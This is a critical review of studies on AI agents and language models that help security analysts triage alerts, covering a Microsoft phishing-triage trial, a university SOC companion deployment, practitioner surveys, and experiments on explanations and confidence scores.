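Bono's best-known results describe a workflow that nobody in the trial actually used. In the live product, the agent closes the alerts that it judges to be false alarms and leaves the malicious ones open for an analyst, as Microsoft's documentation explains. Bono calls this the resolve-benign protocol. People never review the emails that the agent clears, unless someone goes looking for them. (Other security products also close alerts unseen.)

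In the trial, the Aware group reviewed all 25 emails. Bono then calculated what the protocol would have produced by combining the analysts' answers on the "malicious" emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. The main measure was the number of attacks correctly identified per minute of analyst time, relative to the control group:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent makes no errors | Agent has 80% precision and catches 80% of attacks |
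|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to analysts reading fewer harmless emails and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. If 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst who reads everything sees about one attack in every eight or nine emails. A perfect agent would pass on only the attacks.

The productivity score has a serious flaw as a guide to protection, because Bono's formula for the aided analysts includes the agent's precision but not the share of attacks it catches. The formula leaves out attacks that the agent wrongly clears, so an agent that flagged only half of the attacks could get the same score as one that flagged them all.

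The other headline figure is a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of attacks caught). F1 rose from 0.53 in the control group to 0.93 under the protocol. That result comes from the scenario in which the agent makes no errors, so all of its "benign" verdicts are correct and the analysts have no opportunity to raise a false alarm. With the more realistic 80% agent, F1 was 0.77, a 48% improvement.

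Nearly all of that smaller improvement comes from precision, which rose from 42% to 88%. Recall was 70% under the protocol and 79% in the control group. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the difference was four points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497). The p-value implies an interval of very roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial does not show that recall stayed within three points of the manual baseline, which was Bono's own question. Bono's conclusion that the productivity gains do not reduce protection is therefore too strong.

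The size of the adjustment is also a little puzzling. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught a share of attacks 8 to 9 percentage points higher than others did, and the Aware group had fewer of these analysts (11 of 56, compared with 16 of 52 controls). That imbalance should change recall by about one point, not five, unless the other experience levels also differed a lot.

### What would happen to 1,000 reported emails

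Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 120 of them are malicious. An agent with 80% precision and 80% recall flags 120 emails, 96 of them attacks and 24 harmless. It marks the other 880 as benign, including 24 attacks. Without review, all 24 will get through. If analysts behave as they did in the trial, reviewers who see the "benign" verdict will miss about 11 of those attacks, and reviewers who see no verdict will miss about 4.

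Analysts also dismiss some of the attacks that the agent flags. The table includes these and uses the average reading times from the trial.

| Workflow | Attacks missed (of 120) | Harmless emails called malicious (of 880) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 21 | 311 | 39 hours |
| Analysts see the verdicts and review everything | 23 | 133 | 32 hours |
| Resolve-benign | 36 | 13 | 5 hours |
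| Agent without analysts | 24 | 24 | none |

Resolve-benign saves 27 hours compared with reviewing everything, but lets through 13 more attacks. Analysts therefore spend about two hours reading cleared emails for each attack they catch there, compared with about four minutes per attack among the flagged emails.

More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that the agent alone misses fewer attacks than the agent and analysts together under resolve-benign. The analysts correct 11 of the agent's 24 false alarms, but they also reject 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts, so they miss about 12 attacks that it had caught. Their review raises precision but slightly lowers overall performance, with F1 falling from 0.80 to 0.77. The students in the scanning experiment would also have done better by following the cues every time than by combining them with their own judgement.

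A SOC still has reasons to keep its analysts. In a real investigation they could contact the recipient or search for other copies of the email, and somebody has to respond to confirmed attacks. But a second opinion from a less accurate reviewer can easily do harm, particularly if that reviewer can overrule the agent with a single click.

### Do analysts rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts?

Bono argues that they do not, because the Aware group was no more likely than the controls to call the flagged emails malicious and spent more time on malicious emails.

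The acceptance figures mostly support this. The Aware group accepted only 54% of the agent's wrong verdicts. They accepted correct "malicious" verdicts 34 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the controls, who saw no verdicts, had the same gap in how often their own answers matched the agent's. So the analysts seem to have judged these emails for themselves, even though copying the agent would have paid well. Payment depended on score and speed, and analysts earned four points for each attack they identified and one for each harmless email. Copying every verdict would have earned 35 of the 40 possible points in almost no time. The Aware group averaged about 33 and the controls about 29.

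The evidence about time is weaker. Bono reports that the Aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the controls did (p = 0.006), but four of that group's five malicious emails were among the first five in the queue. People often work slowly when a task is new, so some of the extra time could be due to the emails' position rather than careful checking.

Bono's table also seems to mislabel the reading times. It gives them all in seconds, which would mean that the Aware group took 2.8 seconds over each malicious email, 1.8 seconds over each harmless one and 50.5 seconds over the "full corpus". That is too little time to examine an email and its attachments. The numbers would fit if the first two were minutes per email and the third were minutes for the whole queue, since 5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50. This correction doesn't change the 53% comparison or the hours in the worked example.

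A bigger concern is that each analyst saw one wrong "malicious" verdict, in a single session of about 50 minutes, soon after a warning that one in five would be wrong. The trial can't show how analysts behave after several months with an agent that is nearly always right, which is presumably when complacency would develop, if it develops at all.

### Does reviewing the cleared emails add little?

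Bono argues for resolve-benign on the grounds that analysts tend to agree with the agent's "benign" verdicts, so showing them the cleared emails brings little benefit. But 95% of those verdicts were correct, so frequent agreement is weak evidence that review adds little. When the verdict was wrong, the Aware group caught the error 54% of the time. If a 46% catch rate for wrong "malicious" verdicts is evidence of diligence, a 54% rate for wrong "benign" ones doesn't suggest that review is pointless.

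Workload is a better argument for the protocol. In the worked example, analysts reviewing the cleared emails find 13 attacks but also wrongly call about 120 harmless emails malicious. Someone would then have to sort through these emails, of which only one in ten is an attack, a proportion no better than in the original reports.

Two hours may be too long to spend catching some attacks but not others. Most phishing emails probably lead to nothing, and the employee who reported this one was already suspicious of it, but other employees may have received the same message. According to cristinadagamah, the product's automated investigation uses the agent's output to look for similar threats, so a wrong "benign" verdict would presumably prevent that search. Two hours is little time to spend if one stolen password could open a company's payroll system.

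Bono expected the agent to improve, and the value of the review also falls quickly as it does. If the agent missed 2% of attacks instead of 20%, the same 27 hours of review would catch one or two attacks instead of 13. The analysts could then almost certainly make better use of that time.

A SOC could also re-check only a random sample of the cleared emails, with the verdicts hidden. The controls caught 83% of the attacks that the Aware group saw labelled "benign", so hiding the verdict should make the check considerably more sensitive. The sample would have to be separate from the ordinary queue, because if only malicious emails carry a label, analysts will soon learn that the agent has cleared any unlabelled email.

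Such a sample would also give the agent feedback that it otherwise lacks. Analysts can reclassify an email and explain why, and the agent can apply the correction to similar cases. But under resolve-benign, analysts mostly see "malicious" verdicts, so most of their corrections will concern false alarms. An agent that learned mainly from these might start clearing too many emails, and analysts would rarely see the attacks it missed, so they could rarely correct them.

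### How far the results carry

The planted errors were probably easier to catch than real ones. Each wrong "benign" verdict concerned an attack that the agent had actually recognised, so the evidence was there to find. An attack that the agent really misses is likely to be harder for people to catch too, because they look at much the same material. The borrowed explanations were also generic, whereas the explanation for a real error might address the suspicious detail and give a plausible reason to ignore it. Analysts may therefore catch well under 54% of real wrong "benign" verdicts. All the attacks in the trial came from a pool of only 11 emails, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could have shifted the percentages.

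Bono removed 13 people who scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing: four controls, three from the Aware group and six from the Blind group. Bono reports that removing them made no qualitative difference, and the numbers are too small and too evenly spread across the groups to explain the main results. However, removing people for poor scores makes analysts look slightly better than they were.

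Microsoft designed the agent, ran the trial and sells the product. The paper reports the unflattering result about wrong "benign" verdicts, but Microsoft's publicity leaves it out. When the agent went on general sale in November 2025, JeffreyPinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, listed "6.5X more malicious alerts" among its early results. In March 2026, cristinadagamah (2026), in *Security Copilot in Defender*, wrote that the agent finds 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone, and Microsoft (2026) used a similar phrase in June. All three dropped the words "per analyst minute", which turns a rate into a total. The total can't be 6.5 times higher, because the control group found 79% of the attacks.

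The March post used this figure to introduce an extension of the agent to identity and cloud alerts. The trial tested neither type of alert, and Microsoft's trial with identity administrators was a separate study. Microsoft's documentation describes the extended version, still a preview, as the same agent under a new name. The agent can now close alerts about password attacks, or about an account that has gained administrator rights on a cloud system, if it classifies them as false alarms. Analysts can teach the agent by correcting it, but only on email and collaboration alerts.

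## What analysts kept and struck out in working security centres

The analysts in Bono's study spent about 50 minutes on emails that experts had already labelled. Records from a working SOC seldom include the correct answers, but they can show which parts of an AI agent's advice analysts used over months of real decisions.

The fullest records come from the university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two doctoral students worked there as tier 1 analysts during about 14 months of fieldwork and built an AI agent, the "companion", to take over the most repetitive parts of the job. They tried it on their own tickets before offering it to other analysts for the last four months.

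### What the companion did

An analyst enters a ticket number, and the companion's language model calls tools one at a time, using each result to choose the next, until it can write a draft report. For a typical alert, it checks the reputation of the outside address, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted that address, and identifies the machine's owner. The report gives the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action, such as isolating the machine, blocking an address or investigating further.

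The companion's tools could only read data, so a bad draft could mislead an analyst but not change anything on the network. Analysts could question the companion, start again, or rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions for investigating and laying out the report. The model ran inside the SOC to keep sensitive data there. For most of the deployment it was GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open-weight model, and a stronger one might have made fewer mistakes.

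The researchers analysed 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts worked on the tickets, but three of them handled 100 of the 108. For each ticket, the researchers compared the companion's draft with the report the analyst filed. They recorded what the analyst had kept, added or removed, and classed the companion's and the analyst's verdicts as benign, uncertain or malicious. After settling their categories on 30 tickets, two researchers coded the other 78 independently and agreed on 99% of their decisions.

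They also used a program to score how similar the two texts were, ignoring word order. Even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same machines and addresses as the draft.

### Text, verdict and recommended action

Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%).

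Analysts mostly took a draft nearly whole or rewrote much of it. The similarity score was at least 95% on 59 tickets and below 75% on 28. When analysts used only part of a draft, they most often dropped the recommended action and kept almost everything else, as they did on 20 tickets. The 91% figure is therefore a poor measure of trust in the companion's recommendations, since an analyst can file all of its evidence and still reject its conclusion.

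Even the 69% is inflated, because it includes drafts with a "benign" verdict, which proposed no action for an analyst to strike out. The table separates the drafts by verdict. Its three columns of filed verdicts are derived from the study's published counts.

| Companion's verdict | Drafts | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious | Recommended action struck out |
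|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 (60%) |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 (33%) |

Leaving out the benign drafts, analysts kept the recommended action on 36 of 70 tickets, or 51%.

Analysts sometimes struck out actions they had not rejected. On two of the ten "malicious" tickets, somebody had already done what the companion proposed, such as disabling the user's account. The study's definition of a struck action also covers proposals to investigate. An analyst who looks into an uncertain alert, finds nothing and deletes the words "investigate further" has arguably followed the advice. The study doesn't report how many of the 24 struck actions on uncertain alerts were of this kind.

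The analysts' review served almost entirely to correct excessive warnings. Analysts changed the verdict on 36 tickets, making it less serious on 34 and more serious on two. The researchers saw no case in which an analyst added an action that the companion had not proposed.

### Seven outright disagreements

On seven tickets, the companion's verdict was "malicious" but the analyst closed the alert as benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the companion.

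In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a legitimate website that shows visitors their IP address. The detection rule flags such visits because some data-stealing malware uses these sites to report where its victim is. As background, the alert linked to a page about one example of such malware on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs. The companion's draft treated this example as evidence and named the malware as though it were on the computer, while also stating that a search had found no matching activity there.

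According to the researchers, the other six could have gone either way. Five depended on how much weight to give an outside address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a rule for malicious activity. In four of those five, the traffic came from well-known cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and the firewall had already dropped it. The analysts saw this and closed the tickets as benign.

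"Benign" is a questionable label for these four alerts. Anyone can rent a cloud address, so a clean reputation is weak evidence that the traffic is harmless, and an attack that the firewall blocks is still an attempted attack. Yang and colleagues would have put such alerts in a separate category if the attempts were real. The analyst and the companion may have agreed about what happened but used the labels differently. The analyst may have meant "nothing left to do" by "benign", while the companion's draft used "malicious" to mean "hostile traffic". Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how the SOC uses its labels, and better detection would not remove that part.

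### Local knowledge

Many of the other overrides came from a single detection rule. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a computer on a private network from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but on a university network, where students run their own devices, it is not unusual for a student to set one up. The analysts knew this from experience, but none of the companion's tools could supply data on how common such tunnels were.

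Excluding these 15 tickets raises the share of verdicts that analysts kept from 67% to 77% (72 of 93). The 15 overrides are closer to one repeated judgement than to 15 separate ones, which matters in a sample this small.

The analysts were probably right about most of the tunnels, but the fact that student tunnels are common doesn't establish that a particular tunnel belongs to a student. One of these alerts, which the researchers print as an example, names a hacking group that uses the tunnels and includes a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate. The analysts did not always treat the service as harmless. One told the companion to change a report to recommend blocking the service.

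Analysts could give the companion local knowledge in a message or in its system prompt. This would prevent some false alarms, but a careless rule could hide attacks. One analyst told the companion that everything under the university's web domain "is not malicious", which would also cover a university server that an attacker had taken over. If an analyst put such a rule in a prompt, it would work much like the exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found in detection rules. The rule could easily remain after the analyst who wrote it had left, because student analysts stay in this SOC for only one to two years.

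Other SOCs have had the same difficulty. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One manager described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. About half the interviewees blamed unreliable output on this kind of missing context. They were experts in security rather than in language models, so they may have underestimated the models' own faults.

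### Why screenshots may have changed use

In the first four weeks, analysts gave the companion only 1.4% of the SOC's tickets. It presented its lookup results as text, which analysts were unwilling to accept even though it was correct. A language model can invent a result, and they could rule that out only by repeating the lookup. One analyst insisted on doing so with every tool, which defeated the companion's purpose.

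The researchers then made the companion open the web page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot, which the model could not have made up because it could produce only text. The first ticket with screenshots came on 28 May. In the last four weeks of the recorded period, analysts used the companion on 48% of tickets. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of the tickets after the change.

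The researchers conclude that analysts adopt an AI agent when they can quickly verify its output, which is plausible but thinly supported. Median similarity between draft and report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but only three tickets preceded the change, and one of those already scored at least 95%. The growth in use is better evidence, but it could have other causes. During those weeks, analysts were also getting used to the companion and writing their own prompts, and the researchers changed its default prompt in July. Weekly use also depended on who was on shift.

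Convenience could explain part of the effect. The SOC's analysts always attached screenshots to their reports, so the new version did a tedious job for them. The layout of the draft seems to have mattered too. Median similarity was 69.8% under the original default prompt, 94.2% under a revised one that changed only the layout, and 98.2% under prompts that analysts wrote themselves. These groups contain different tickets and analysts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that analysts reuse more of a draft when it already looks like the report they have to file.

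Explaining a tool's output does not guarantee that analysts will use it. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier AI tool that explained its output to analysts in a SOC, but they made limited use of it and it did not make them more accurate.

Analysts could check the screenshots, but the study doesn't record whether they did so before filing them. A screenshot also proves only that a lookup returned a certain result. In the malware error, the companion had looked up the sample on VirusTotal, so a screenshot would have shown a genuine page about real malware that had no connection with the computer.

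Some of the time analysts save must come from lookups they no longer make themselves. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed themselves on eight tickets, doing each once with an earlier version of the companion and once without it. The second attempt was easier because they already knew the case, so the fairest comparison uses only first attempts. These averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the companion, though on different tickets. In the later deployment, the fastest of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes. That included waiting for the draft, which left a few minutes at most to review it.

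### The "benign" drafts that nobody overruled

All 38 of the companion's "benign" drafts became benign tickets. Nobody independently re-examined those tickets, so it is unclear whether the companion was right every time or the analysts accepted some errors. Accepted errors are a real possibility, because Bono's analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that an agent had wrongly called benign.

The companion's known mistakes are of the opposite kind. Besides the malware error, the researchers found one fabrication, a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool's results. The analyst discovered it by asking where the address had come from. This single catch is weak evidence for the researchers' view that analysts stayed vigilant. Both errors also overstated the threat, which gave the analyst something specific to question. An analyst reading a draft that overlooks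 a sign of an attack has no such cue. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

The way the study selected analysts and tickets probably made errors easier to catch. Managers offered the companion only to experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the SOC, because they were less likely to miss its mistakes. The analysts decided which tickets to give it and may have kept the strangest ones for themselves. They also knew they were using an unofficial experimental tool at their own risk. New analysts with an approved product might well check its output less.

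Without ground truth, the overrides can't be judged right or wrong either. Some of the 34 struck actions may have been good advice, and some of the 33 uncertain or "malicious" drafts that analysts closed as benign may have concerned real attacks. The study therefore gives acceptance rates, but not how often analysts caught wrong recommendations or rejected correct ones.

### What analysts at eSentire asked for

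The companion put a verdict in its draft whether or not the analyst wanted one, but analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, had an ordinary chatbot and could choose what to ask. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 of these analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

Analysts asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious, in about 4% of queries. In around half, they wanted an explanation: 21% of queries were about what a command, script or process did, 15% were requests for a definition, and 14% were requests for the model to explain something. In another 16%, analysts asked it to edit or summarise text. The queries that did not seek a judgement were therefore not all requests for evidence.

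Analysts seldom asked for a verdict even on computer commands, where one would often be useful. They did so in 3% of the 950 queries about commands, and those requests came from only seven people.

CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency whose researchers analysed the data, concluded that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. That may be true, but the setting also discouraged analysts from asking the chatbot for a verdict. It could explain a command but often lacked the information to judge the incident, because it had no access to eSentire's internal systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

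Analysts could also get a judgement without asking for one. Singh and colleagues found that many answers to questions about commands pointed out suspicious behaviour, described risks and recommended next steps, so an analyst who asked only what a command did might get a fairly clear hint that it was malicious. The researchers did not systematically code the answers or record what analysts decided afterwards. The 4% is therefore a share of requests, and the study cannot show how often analysts relied on the model's judgement.

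One analyst stopped using the chatbot after it gave two wrong answers in a row, the second a misclassification. Two others encountered apparent errors but kept using it for months. The data come from these analysts' first year with the tool, and their habits may have changed since. CSIRO plans to follow up with two years of data.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour in 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters mostly described the models as decision support and rarely gave them full control of a response, partly because verifying their output took work. The researchers could not confirm that the posters held the jobs they claimed.

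### Stated trust and recorded behaviour

Surveys suggest that many practitioners trust AI more than the eSentire queries might imply. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports the answers of 536 IT and security professionals. The survey asked where they were confident in AI decisions made without human involvement. They could choose several tasks:

| Task | Respondents confident in AI without human involvement |
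|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Prioritising vulnerabilities | 40% |
| Triaging or prioritising alerts | 37% |
| Responding to incidents | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

More respondents trusted AI with triage than with confirming a real threat, which is hard to reconcile because triage includes deciding whether an alert is a real attack. They may have been thinking of ranking the queue, which the survey placed in the same option as triage. Only 10% of respondents were SOC analysts, so the figures describe the wider security profession.

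About two-thirds of respondents also said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times. These counts can't be converted into error rates without knowing how many recommendations each team received. For example, 20 misleading recommendations in 100,000 is a much lower error rate than five in 50.

The 32% who answered "never" are even harder to interpret. Some may have had excellent tools or used them very little. Others may have missed the errors, since only a quarter of respondents said their organisation tracked the share of real threats the AI catches. SANS (2026) discloses that vendors including Microsoft and Google sponsored the survey, although the results are hardly favourable to their products.

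*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning in their SOC. Only 36% of respondents had made it part of a defined workflow, while 43% used it without one. SOCs without a defined workflow may have no record of what the AI recommended, in which case they could not calculate an acceptance rate.

The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed were more wary. Of five risks, including invented output, they rated excessive reliance on language models as the most serious, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss attacks. Most wanted a person to verify the models' output before it took effect, but a few admitted that they did not always do this themselves, and others may have been reluctant to say so. Interviewees blamed skipped checks on time pressure, fatigue and growing familiarity with the tool, among other things.

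All but one of the 25 said they distrusted the companies that provide language models, mostly because of the sensitive data involved, but 19 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOCs.

Most of the interviewees also thought a language model should err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The university companion came close to this, labelling 70 of 108 alerts uncertain or malicious, and analysts closed 33 of those as benign. Whether this is safer than a more decisive tool depends on how carefully people make those 33 decisions. It also offers no protection when the model wrongly labels an attack benign.

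Some interviewees expected checking to weaken over time. One SOC manager described people skipping a review because the tool had worked well, then skipping it "again and again", until the model was making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. At the university, one of the heaviest users said near the end of the study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This may only mean that the Companion was useful. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports how the Companion's use grew from week to week, but not whether analysts changed fewer of its verdicts as they came to depend on it.

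## Experiments on expertise, explanations and confidence scores

Experiments can use cases with known answers, which the university SOC's records lacked, and can vary who receives the advice and how it is presented. But most experiments on AI advice in security report only whether people do better on average with the tool, and few measure the catch rate separately.

### Non-experts on a familiar and an unfamiliar task

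*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could make up for a lack of security experience. In one task, 34 people from varied backgrounds judged whether emails were phishing. In the other, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity, but had never worked as analysts, judged whether samples of network traffic were intrusions. Each person judged half the cases alone and half while questioning a model, which was Llama 2 7B for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic. Both models are very weak by current standards.

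| | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails recognised | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| "Phishing" answers that were right | 73% | 77% | 60% |
| Intrusions recognised | 59% | 75% | 50% |
| "Intrusion" answers that were right | 73% | 78% | 100% |

On both tasks, people with the model had a higher F1 score than either people alone or the model alone, but the model's solo results come from only six emails and four traffic samples. In Bono's phishing trial, by contrast, the analysts' review lowered the agent's score.

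The gains are also uncertain. The percentages for intrusions match 18 of 24 recognised with the model and 24 of 41 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone did the intrusion task without the model first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In the phishing task, where the order varied, participants tended to improve over time whether they started with or without the model.

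Tariq and colleagues did not plant any errors, but they did count what happened when a person and the model disagreed:

| | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Person was wrong and switched to the model's right answer | 14 | 14 |
| Person was wrong and ignored the model's right answer | 8 | 6 |
| Person was right and switched to the model's wrong answer | 3 | 5 |

When participants were wrong and the model was right, they accepted its answer 64% of the time on emails and 70% on traffic. Their catch rate can't be calculated without the number of times they resisted wrong advice, which is not given. Going by its overall error rates, the model gave roughly 12 wrong answers on emails and six on traffic, so participants may have resisted most of the wrong advice on emails but hardly any on traffic.

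These counts are very small, and the two tasks had different participants and models. The pattern is still plausible, because most people have seen phishing emails and have some basis for disagreeing with a model about them, but few have had to interpret port numbers and connection counts. The study included no professionals, so it cannot show whether they would catch more errors.

### Routine questions and harder ones

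In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) compared 11 master's students who worked unaided with 10 who could use any language model. All had some background in cybersecurity. They answered questions about phishing, passwords, suspicious logins and defences against various attacks. The researchers had graded each question as easy, medium or hard.

The group with models did better on the routine questions. The largest gap was on a legitimate email, which 18% of the unaided group and 88% of the aided group recognised as harmless. On the hard questions, the results were mixed. Aided students more often gave the expected answer, automated response systems, for attacks that flood a service with traffic. But they often recommended redundancy (spare copies of systems) against stealthy intruders and previously unknown software flaws, where it offers little protection. Several also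 missed a question whose correct answer was sharing threat intelligence.

Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the models misled some students on these questions. That may well be true, but the study did not test wrong advice separately or have the models answer alone. A student who chose the wrong defence may have followed a bad suggestion, misunderstood a good one, or not asked a model at all, as some students did not use one on every question.

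The researchers also argue that resilient people benefit more from language models. They measured resilience with six questions about recovering from stress. Resilience scores correlated more strongly with accuracy in the aided group (0.86) than in the unaided group (0.49), but with so few students the difference is not statistically significant. The scores could range from 6 to 30, yet the aided group averaged 17.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.88, which is oddly narrow. Half the questions are worded negatively. If the researchers added up the answers without reversing those questions, the two halves would roughly cancel and nearly everyone would score about 18. This may be what happened, since the paper describes the score as a plain sum.

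In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, the researchers had an imitation of ChatGPT suggest MD5, an old method that makes stolen passwords easy to recover. The developers' trust in the generated code was high even when it was insecure. Their professional experience evidently did not make them suspicious of the suggestion, although developers are not necessarily experts in password storage.

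### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

An explanation can expose a tool's mistake by showing the evidence behind its recommendation, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) report in *Too Much to Trust?* that SOC analysts were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

Rastogi and colleagues studied attitudes by surveying 248 practitioners and interviewing 24. They did not compare how often analysts accepted accurate and inaccurate outputs. One interviewee said that extra information with 60% accuracy would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were. The time saved depends on that learning, because analysts who can't quickly tell the accurate 60% from the inaccurate 40% have to check everything or accept the errors.

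A calculation shows what an explanation has to achieve. Suppose 5% of a tool's verdicts are wrong, and acting on a wrong verdict leads to 300 minutes of cleanup. Suppose also that an analyst who investigates from scratch takes 10 minutes and is always right.

| What the analyst does | Average time spent on the alert | Average cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the verdict unchecked | 0 min | 15 min | 15 min |
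| Investigates from scratch | 10 min | 0 min | 10 min |
| Spends one minute checking specific evidence, which exposes 80% of errors | 1.4 min | 3 min | 4.4 min |
| Spends one minute reading a persuasive explanation, which exposes 20% of errors | 1.1 min | 12 min | 13.1 min |

The times in the last two rows include a full investigation whenever the analyst finds an error. An explanation is useful here if it replaces a ten-minute investigation with a one-minute check that finds most mistakes. If checking the explanation also takes ten minutes, the analyst might as well redo the investigation, and an analyst in a hurry will probably skip both. The persuasive explanation is quick to read but exposes too few errors for analysts to rely on it.

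The answer also depends on the tool's accuracy. If only 1% of verdicts were wrong, operators who accepted them unchecked would lose an average of three minutes per verdict, so a full investigation would no longer be worthwhile. A good one-minute check would still bring the total down to about 1.7 minutes.

Specific claims are the easiest to check, such as the suspicious link in one of Bono's examples or the lookups that the university companion documented with screenshots. Making an explanation longer doesn't help much. One analyst told Rastogi and colleagues, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Interviewees mostly wanted to know what had triggered the alert and what to do next. Knowing the trigger helps them check the verdict, but a list of next steps mainly helps them act on the verdict, whether or not it is right.

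Rastogi and colleagues summarise the interviews as a curve showing that trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They based the curve on trust scores they assigned to analysts' statements, so it does not measure how often analysts followed recommendations.

The paper also reports a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role. Average triage time was 4.1 minutes with basic explanations and 3.3 minutes with adapted ones, and the share of cases in which analysts' trust matched the model's confidence was 64% and 82% respectively. The paper does not give the number of participants. Matching trust to confidence is also a poor test of judgement, because an analyst who fully trusts a confident but wrong verdict counts as a success.

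### Confidence scores and confident wording

Operators should be able to use a confidence score to decide which recommendations most need checking. A language model's wording also conveys confidence, and this seems to affect whether people follow its advice. In the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues classed 49% of the model's answers as definite, such as a statement that an email was phishing. Participants' odds of following the advice were nearly five times as high when it was definite (p = 0.026).

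The study concludes that people follow confident advice even when it is wrong. Some participants did, but the experimenters did not randomly assign how confident the wording was, so the model may have sounded surer about the easier emails, where participants were more likely to agree with it anyway. A better test would randomly assign people to see either a confident or a hesitant version of the same wrong answer.

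*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants, not all of them professional analysts, triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. According to the paper, assertive wording increased acceptance of the tool's recommendations, and people who met early errors kept overriding the tool after it improved. But the text gives no number of participants, acceptance rates or statistical tests, so readers can't tell how large either effect was.

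The described design is also hard to reconcile with the results. Malamas and Koutras write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour. If so, there was no comparison group without early errors. The comparison may have been between participants who noticed the errors and those who did not, but then the difference could reflect their skill or initial scepticism.

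The stated source of advice may also affect how people respond to it. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot in which participants trusted identical security advice less when it was attributed to an AI system than to a human adviser. This is an early result about trust. A general reluctance to follow AI would lower acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice.

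Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose tying confidence to the cost of mistakes. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The analyst should therefore escalate when

**p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)**

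If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who closes an alert marked "20% likely to be an attack" because 20% sounds low would therefore be making a mistake. The proposed display would first calibrate the probabilities so that about 20% of the alerts with a 20% score are attacks. It would then show the probability, a label for uncertainty, and a recommendation to escalate or close.

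Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea in a simulation with no people. They trained two standard classifiers on a public collection of labelled network traffic and applied a fixed escalation rule to represent each type of display:

| Classifier and rule | Attacks closed | Harmless alerts escalated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, escalate at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, escalate at 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
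| Logistic regression, calibrated, escalate at 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, escalate at 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, escalate at 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, calibrated, escalate at 9% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

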